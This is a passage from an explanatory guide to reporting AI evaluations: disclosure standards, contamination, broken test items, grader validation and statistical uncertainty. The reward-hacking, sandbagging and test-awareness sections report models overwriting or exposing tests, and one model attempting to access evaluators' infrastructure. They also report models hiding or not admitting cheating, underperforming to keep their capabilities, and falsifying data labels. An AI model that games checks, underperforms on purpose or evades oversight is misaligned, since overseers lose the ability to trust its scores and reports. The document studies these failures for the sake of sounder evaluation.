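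The three companies also left out different details when reporting results from a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

No report earned any credit on the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were:

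- sample questions from the benchmarks
- full details of elicitation
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk.

Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how they would combine into a higher or lower risk level. Its report also covered a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

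Reed and colleagues also show how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, but OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the format in its report but had not explained what difference it might make. It did describe very clearly how it changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

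The same problem affects the study's own demonstration of why baselines matter. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, a much more informative comparison, and found that Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, which biases that comparison in Gemini's favour.

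Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time. They called for similar studies of later models, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM scoring of the 2026 reports. Some recent third-party reports do supply facts that STREAM asks for. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, states that OpenAI's filters for biological content were off during the tests and that the main results came from a representative launch candidate. A few good examples can't show whether reporting has improved across the industry, and three reports from one spring are a small sample for comparison.

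### Machine-readable records

Scoring a report by hand is slow. Software could check thousands of results for missing details, but only if evaluators stored them in a common format. The EvalEval Coalition launched such a format, Every Eval Ever, in February 2026 (*Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*). Each record describes one evaluation run in four main blocks, which cover the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. A record can also link to a separate file with the answer to every question. Converters automatically translate logs from three common evaluation frameworks into the format.

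The table below shows part of a real record from the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, with the field names in plain English.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Organisation behind the result | Arcadia Impact |
| Relationship to the model's developer | Third party |
| Type of source | Evaluation run |
| Model | grok-2-1212 |
| Evaluation software | Inspect AI, version 0.3.87 |
| Benchmark | GAIA |
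| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1; higher is better |
| Score | 0.03846 |

Even these few fields record details that leaderboards often omit, such as who ran the test and which version of the software they used. The score of 1/26 could mean one right answer out of 26 or two out of 52, so a reader also needs the number of questions to judge how reliable the score is. The format has a field for this, but Batzner and colleagues found that only 30% of records included it, averaged across the 31 reporting formats in their collection.

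The format requires few fields, so that contributors can add old or incomplete results. Nobody can quietly overwrite an accepted record, and conflicting results stay side by side, so both LLaMA scores can appear, each with its own harness. Because the format requires so little, many records lack detail. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Averaged across the formats, 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that ran the model. The platform was unknown or missing for 98% of individual results.

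The collection also contains scores that share a name but measure different things. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss on the text and N is the text's length. Some researchers count the length in tokens, others in words. With the same loss, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Engineers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they measured the original per token and the compressed version per word, the compressed version would appear seriously damaged even if it weren't.

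*Evaluation Cards* adds descriptions of benchmarks and models to these run records, and flags what is missing. It shows researchers a list of absent settings, and shows policymakers a plain statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted. It also traces each score to its exact source. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced-math part of one version of the benchmark, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a separate format for short summaries of evaluations.

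Evaluation Cards applied its system to about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these settings are only the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it also checked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and no record included either. When developers and third parties had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, third parties supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

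Some of this gap may come from how the data was collected. Over 70% of the results in Every Eval Ever come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and a sampling temperature given only in a paper's appendix may be missing from the record. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a computer can find than of what evaluators have documented. The difference hardly matters to a supervisor who wants to compare hundreds of models.

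Outside checks are also rare, as 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. The team could compare results from several organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise, especially on small benchmarks.

More complete records would also save money. IBM Research reports an estimate that reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever would cost up to $370,000. This excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more.

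### What to withhold, and from whom

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the information the evaluator hopes the model lacks. A report can also draw attention to a dangerous method that few people had considered. Once test questions are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without having the ability being tested.

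The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers:

1. Public: the research question, the general methods, the models tested, the background of any human participants, the main results and the study's limitations. For benchmarks, this includes one sample question, with hazardous details removed.
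2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and the techniques used to improve the model's performance.
3. Private: specific weaknesses in a model, the data that made it better at biology, and private test sets. Only those who need the information to make decisions or reduce the risk should see it.

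The tier can depend on the result. The Forum would keep a serious weakness private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details should be less hazardous. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but outsiders reading a thin report can't tell whether the company is withholding dangerous findings or didn't write much down.

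The experts also disagreed about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their techniques, but there was too little consensus to put them in the public tier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests disclosing the number of hours spent, or general approaches such as the use of tools. This caution may help to explain why no report in the STREAM study described elicitation in full, but it does not explain the missing sample questions, which the Forum had already placed in the public tier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all Forum members and published their reports after it gave this advice.

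Under STREAM, a developer may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. Readers still cannot examine these details, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to publish by default and to justify what they withhold. At a minimum, it wants them to publish the test's purpose and method, the system and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. They should decide separately which further details to share with the public, with trusted bodies and with the developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked to stop it. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can still describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps provide harmless synthetic examples.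 The Forum allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The Institute's default is better because most facts about a test, such as the number of questions or the temperature, are of no use to an attacker.

The institute accepts that evaluators should hold back part of a benchmark to protect it from contamination, and thinks the share may have to be large because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. How much to withhold is still under debate. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the other tasks. It also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, into its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked. SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests or the scores on individual tasks, which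 makes it hard for them to train a model to pass. But developers then can't spot wrong answers in the key, so SecureBio or another party with access to the questions has to look for them.

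## Checking that a score means what it appears to mean

A score can be wrong even when the evaluator has recorded every setting. The model may have seen the answers in training, or the answer key may contain mistakes. OpenAI wants reports to explain how evaluators looked for such problems and how confirmed cases affected the scoring. Some problems raise a score and others lower it, so a plausible score isn't evidence that there are none. For example, a model could score 60 out of 100 after remembering ten answers it could not have worked out and having ten correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty key. The two errors cancel out, so 60 is the right score, but correcting only the key would raise it to 70.

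### Contamination

Contamination raises a score because the model already knows the answers or can look them up. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real problems from public software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that leading models from three companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the original fixes. An evaluator can test for this by asking the model for details of a task that are missing from the prompt. If the model supplies them, it has probably seen the task. Failing to supply them is weaker evidence that it has not, since a model may benefit from material it cannot recite.

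An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe a search through old test logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, models had looked up walkthroughs and answers online, and at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. CAISI's *Background* cites a much larger effect in tests by the company Scale AI, where models' performance fell by about 15% when the testers blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

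Turning off the internet removes this risk, but it also takes away something real users have. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets models install software and visit a few approved sites on cyber tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The report should state whether the questions were public, what the model could reach online and what any memory test found.

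### Broken items

A flawed test item usually lowers the score because it fails a correct answer. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required particular code details and so rejected many working solutions.

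OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found flaws in about 82, or 59.4% of those audited. The Decoder seriously misread this figure as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked these problems because o3 struggled with them, so flawed ones were probably over-represented. The flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Evaluators should therefore report how many items they checked, how they chose them, and whether they removed or repaired the flawed ones.

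An audit of failures alone will miss items that are too easy to pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents consistently fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. They also suggest writing a program to solve each task, to prove that a solution exists. Broken items can also help reveal contamination, because a model that passes a test requiring an unstated detail may well have seen the original answer.

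### Refusals

Refusals lower a capability score, and the size of the effect depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it knew the answers to all 20 questions it refused, it could have scored 80%. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which is doubtful if the refused questions were the most specialised.

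A keyword search will find obvious refusals but may miss vague or partial answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look for these by reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs. Testing a version of the model that refuses less is better still. OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute such a version of GPT-5.5 for their cyber tests, and CAISI's experts used it when the launch version refused. The report should give the number of refusals, the rule for scoring them, and the model version that produced each result.

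### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend, such as editing the tests that check the work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of them came from reward hacking, and counting only genuine successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

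According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. This works well when few runs are suspicious. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

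| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon at 50% reliability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluation is less valuable when it has to rely on the developer's own numbers.

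Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded without the shortcut. Excluding cheating runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. When time allows, evaluators should close the loophole and run the task again.

Cheating is less common on most benchmarks than it was on METR's. CAISI found that models looked up solutions in at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs and disabled checks in at least 0.2%. The cheating rate was 4.8% on its version of CVE-Bench, where models have to attack a server through a particular flaw. Some models instead crashed the server by flooding it or by similar means, and the scorer gave them credit.

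CAISI calls a solution cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, regardless of how the model understood the rules. This is the right definition for interpreting a score, although it increases the need for clear rules. The old CVE-Bench prompt used by CAISI forbade looking up additional details of the flaw, but CAISI staff thought it reasonable for a model to download the source code and inspect it. A model that followed the rule strictly was therefore at a disadvantage. The new prompt allows models to download the source code but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

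Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it studied tried to cheat on some of the institute's cyber tasks. One model, stuck on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. When testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the model did. They should report how many runs they reviewed, how many they disqualified and what the score would be if the disqualified runs were treated differently.

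### Validating an automated grader

An automated grader can score answers too high or too low, so the International Network recommends comparing its grades with human judgements. To do this, the evaluator draws a random sample of answers covering every model and type of question. Qualified people grade the sample by the same rubric, without seeing the automated grades. They record how often they disagree with one another, since a grader can hardly match human judgement if the humans don't agree. The evaluator then compares the automated grades with the grades the humans settled on.

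Suppose a model has given 2,000 answers and people grade 200 of them, accepting 100 and rejecting 100 (all figures here are invented). The automated grader accepts 90 of the answers that people accepted and 20 of those they rejected.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People reject | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The grader agrees with people on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85%. On these answers, the model scores 55% according to the grader and 50% according to people, so the grader's score is 5 points too high. If the grader's score across all 2,000 answers is 57%, the evaluator can correct it to about 52%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network suggests, which combines many automated grades with a few human ones. The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 200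 answers.

It would also be wrong to apply the same correction to another model. Take a weaker model that gets only 10% of its answers right, and assume that the grader makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates as before. It would accept 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones:

0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27%

The weaker model's score is now 17 points too high, and the grader shows a gap of only 28 points between the models when the real gap is 40. The report should therefore give both error rates, and the evaluator should include every model in the sample. A useless grader can still have a high rate of overall agreement with people. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a grader that accepts every answer will agree with people 95% of the time.

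Random samples seldom contain the strange answers that a grader marks wrongly, so the evaluator should deliberately include some when testing the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that the language-model judge in WebArena, a test of how well AI systems use websites, accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

Programs that look for cheating also need to be validated. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. CAISI uses several reviewer models and tells them the intended solution, which made them much more reliable on hacking exercises.

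### Ten agentic benchmarks under review

Grading is harder when an agent has to change files, attack a server or book a flight, because it can succeed, or appear to succeed, in many ways. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agentic benchmarks and earlier reports of their problems, then drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main conditions are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the scorer pass the agent if and only if it completed the task.

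The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The researchers then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular flaws.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by changing nothing | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
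| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests that check its work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and the judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

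On τ-bench, an agent that gave only empty replies outscored one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. SWE-Lancer's designers stored the tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and replace them without the password. On CVE-Bench, the researchers used the checklist to find and fix two flaws. One let an agent pass by putting a delay command anywhere in a database query, even if the database never ran it. The fixes reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

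These results justify suspicion of agentic scores, but they don't show that seven in ten agentic benchmarks are invalid in general. The researchers chose popular benchmarks, and their checklist gives a small flaw the same weight as a fatal one. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by tampering, but the scores of agents that don't tamper would be unaffected. For any benchmark, evaluators should also report the score of an agent that does nothing, since running one takes almost no effort.

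### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers a capability score, which is dangerous if a low score would clear the model for release. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should minimise the risk of sandbagging when they elicit a model's abilities (Apollo Research, 2026). To detect it, evaluators can give the model a reason to fail and compare its score with its score on an otherwise identical test without that reason. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has detected sandbagging in some models this way. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

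Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment. On two of the sandbagging tests, the model answered every question correctly with and without the incentive to underperform. On a third, it had a reason to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. Its answers alone showed almost no sign of sandbagging.

Apollo also examined the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working through a problem. On the third test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as its developers intend. The share was 0% in the counterfactual samples. In some traces, the model explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

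GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag. Or it may have answered honestly because it recognised a test for sandbagging, in which case it might still underperform on a test it did not recognise. Either would produce a score near 100%. The counterfactual can't distinguish between them, because the two versions should differ only in the incentive, but they also differed in how recognisable the test was.

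The samples without clear signs of awareness provide some reassurance. They made up 48% of the samples with the incentive, and the model got only about 0.4% of that full set wrong. Even if every error fell in the 48%, the model's accuracy there was above 99%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the International Network regards measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

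Spoken awareness of being tested has become more common in OpenAI's models. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed it, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed up to May 2026. A fall in the rate would also be hard to interpret. Writing about GPT-5.6 in a passage that Forkast quotes, Apollo warned that less spoken awareness could mean the awareness had become "less visible to evaluators".

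In a safety evaluation, a system that is aware of being tested would usually look better behaved than it is. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it means that no behavioural result could fully reassure developers.

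The report should give the score and the rate of spoken awareness both with and without the incentive, explain how the evaluators rated awareness, and state whether they could read the model's full reasoning. AISI, for instance, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### Blind and held-out tests

Keeping some tasks secret prevents much contamination and can help reveal it, so SecureBio compares scores on its held-out and shared tasks. It prohibits companies from training on either set. If a hypothetical model scored 80% on the shared tasks and 65% on the held-out ones, a leak of the shared tasks could explain the gap, but so could harder questions in the held-out set. A leak would be the more likely explanation if older models had done equally well on both sets before SecureBio shared any tasks.

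In a blind test, the developer submits a model without seeing any of the test data. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of such tests called AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and a task for each, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers can then compare their models on data that none of them could have trained on.

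The programme is still very small. It began with three tests, which covered quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, and it had results from one model. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. For now, NIST's *FAQs* caution readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

Keeping test items secret does not prevent reward hacking or sandbagging, and it can make broken items last longer because fewer people see them. Secrecy also depends on who runs the model, because an evaluator that sends private tasks to a company's servers has to trust the company not to keep them. When METR tests open-source models on its private tasks, it uses only providers that retain no data.

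### A dated list of checks

No list of checks can be complete. People made SWE-bench Verified by reviewing an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI still found the flaws described above. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. New models also find new shortcuts. The rubric in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* has an "other" category for kinds of cheating that nobody has listed yet. A sceptic could argue that a completed checklist gives readers false confidence, and that they would be more careful without one.

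This is a good argument against marking checks only as "passed". A dated list that gives the extent of each check is more useful, because readers can see what the evaluator did not examine. The developer with the simulated networks might fill one in as follows after its 50 attempts (all details are invented).

| Distortion | Check | Finding | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 9 November: asked the model to describe each network before the test; blocked the internet during it | No correct details | None found |
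| Broken items | 10 November: a professional attacked eight of the ten networks | All eight can be taken over | Failures on the other two prove little |
| Grader error | 11 November: gave the scoring program 20 correct files and 20 false ones | No errors | None found |
| Refusals | 16 November: searched all 50 logs and read ten in full | Two refusals | Reran both attempts; no takeover |
| Reward hacking | 17 November: two AI reviewers read every log, and a person read the seven they flagged | One success came through a fault in the simulator | Fixed the fault and repeated all five attempts on that network; no takeover |
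| Test awareness | 18 November: read the reasoning in ten logs | Four mention a test | Unknown |
| Sandbagging | Not examined | None | Unknown |

If researchers discover a new way to tamper with simulated networks in January, the dates will show that the developer could not have looked for it. The last two rows matter more for the decision to publish the weights. The model failed to take over any network, and its reasoning mentioned a test in four of the ten logs, but the developer never checked whether it was failing on purpose. An outside reviewer could reasonably ask the developer to check this before accepting the claim.

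## Stating uncertainty and limitations

Removing every known fault from a test still leaves chance. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it with every score, along with the number of questions. For answers marked simply right or wrong, it is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of questions:

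√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 64% to 76%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true rate.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the test has 40 passages of text, with five questions about each. A model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so five questions on one passage provide less information than five unrelated ones. Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets a whole group right or wrong. The design effect then shows how much the grouping inflates the variance.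 With groups of m = 5 and a correlation of 0.3, it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

Because of the grouping, the 200 questions give only as much information as about 91 independent ones (200/2.2). The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, to 4.8 points. This changes the decision for a buyer who wants to be confident that the model's true rate is above 62%.

| | Independent questions | 40 groups of five |
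|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Standard error | 3.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 95% interval | 64% to 76% | 61% to 79% |
| Whole interval above 62%? | Yes | No |

The effect can be larger on real benchmarks. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, but by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the correction varies so much between benchmarks, evaluators cannot guess it and need the result for every question to calculate it. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates the correction from the files that evaluation harnesses already produce.

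Asking each question several times makes a score more precise, but an evaluator should not count 200 questions asked five times as 1,000 questions. The evaluator should average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half. Repeats cannot cut the variance in this example by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

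To compare two models, evaluators should look at the difference between them on each question. Suppose a second model scores 64% on the same 200 independent questions, six points below the first. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the interval for the difference is roughly −3 to +15 points, so the models might be equally good. But both models probably find many of the same questions hard. If their results have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the interval narrows to 0.2 to 11.8 points, and the first model is probably better. Comparing the models question by question requires no extra testing, but it does require both sets of question-level results, which published reports seldom include.

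### When a test finds no failures

A safeguard test often ends with no failures, and the formula above then gives a standard error of zero, which clearly understates the uncertainty. Suppose a model refuses forbidden requests in all 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this. By the usual 5% standard, the result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful answers per million such requests. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

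Rarer failures take many more trials to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, while one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 and one in 10,000 about 30,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would complete it without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur argues that such benchmarks are useful for common failures and nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones, which seems right.

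A small sample can easily miss a real problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task given by Apollo Research. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of finding no false labels. Apollo also found none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The upper bound on the falsification rate in those runs is about 0.015%, but it applies only to that task with that kind of prompt.

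These bounds also assume independent trials, which are hard to achieve when people attack a model. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Fixed prompts written from the same few templates are clustered, like questions about one passage. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, 300 prompts give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur regards this adjustment as an approximation and prefers to model the clustering directly. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so they have to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

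An evaluation that sends each prompt only once can miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when it received the same prompt repeatedly, even with fixed settings. In the first experiments, the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few samples and levelled off only after many more.

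When an attack fails, the evaluator must also show that it could have worked. Suppose a red-teaming procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of safe models, the same failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore wants evaluators to try the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and report how often it succeeds.

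Even a well-measured bound covers only requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attackers' requests, and a claim about failures after release needs separate evidence of that.

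Many model reports lack even the figures a reader needs to calculate a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gave four harmful results among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

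### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The interval around 70% treats the 200 questions as a sample from a much larger set of similar questions. Someone who cares only about those 200 needs a different interval. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), separates the two cases. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

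If the model in the example gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, but its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from 64% to 76%. A developer checking a new version against its own fixed set of tests may only need the benchmark accuracy, but a buyer whose staff will ask questions that are not on the test needs the generalized accuracy.

Confidence intervals are usually calculated from the average score and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. These intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark samples. NIST's *New Report* explains that they are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty about the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark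 but not on the wider set of questions.

Keller and colleagues also propose using a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. In an invented example, a model with an ability of 1.5 would have a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0.5 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.5. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, so it can estimate how a model would do on unseen questions.

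The researchers tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). In the GPQA-Diamond comparison that NIST shows, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest intervals. Averaging several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

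That extra precision depends on more assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but a badly specified statistical model could give an interval that is narrow and wrong. An evaluator with results from only one AI model also has much less information about difficulty than NIST had from 22. The simple average is therefore a sensible default for small tests.

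The mixed model can also help evaluators inspect the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for language models.

Two equal scores can reflect different patterns of error. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. More of the variation on the table task was between questions, whereas on the logic task the models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A user could therefore learn which tables to check by hand, but would find it harder to know which logic answers to check.

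### How consistently agents perform

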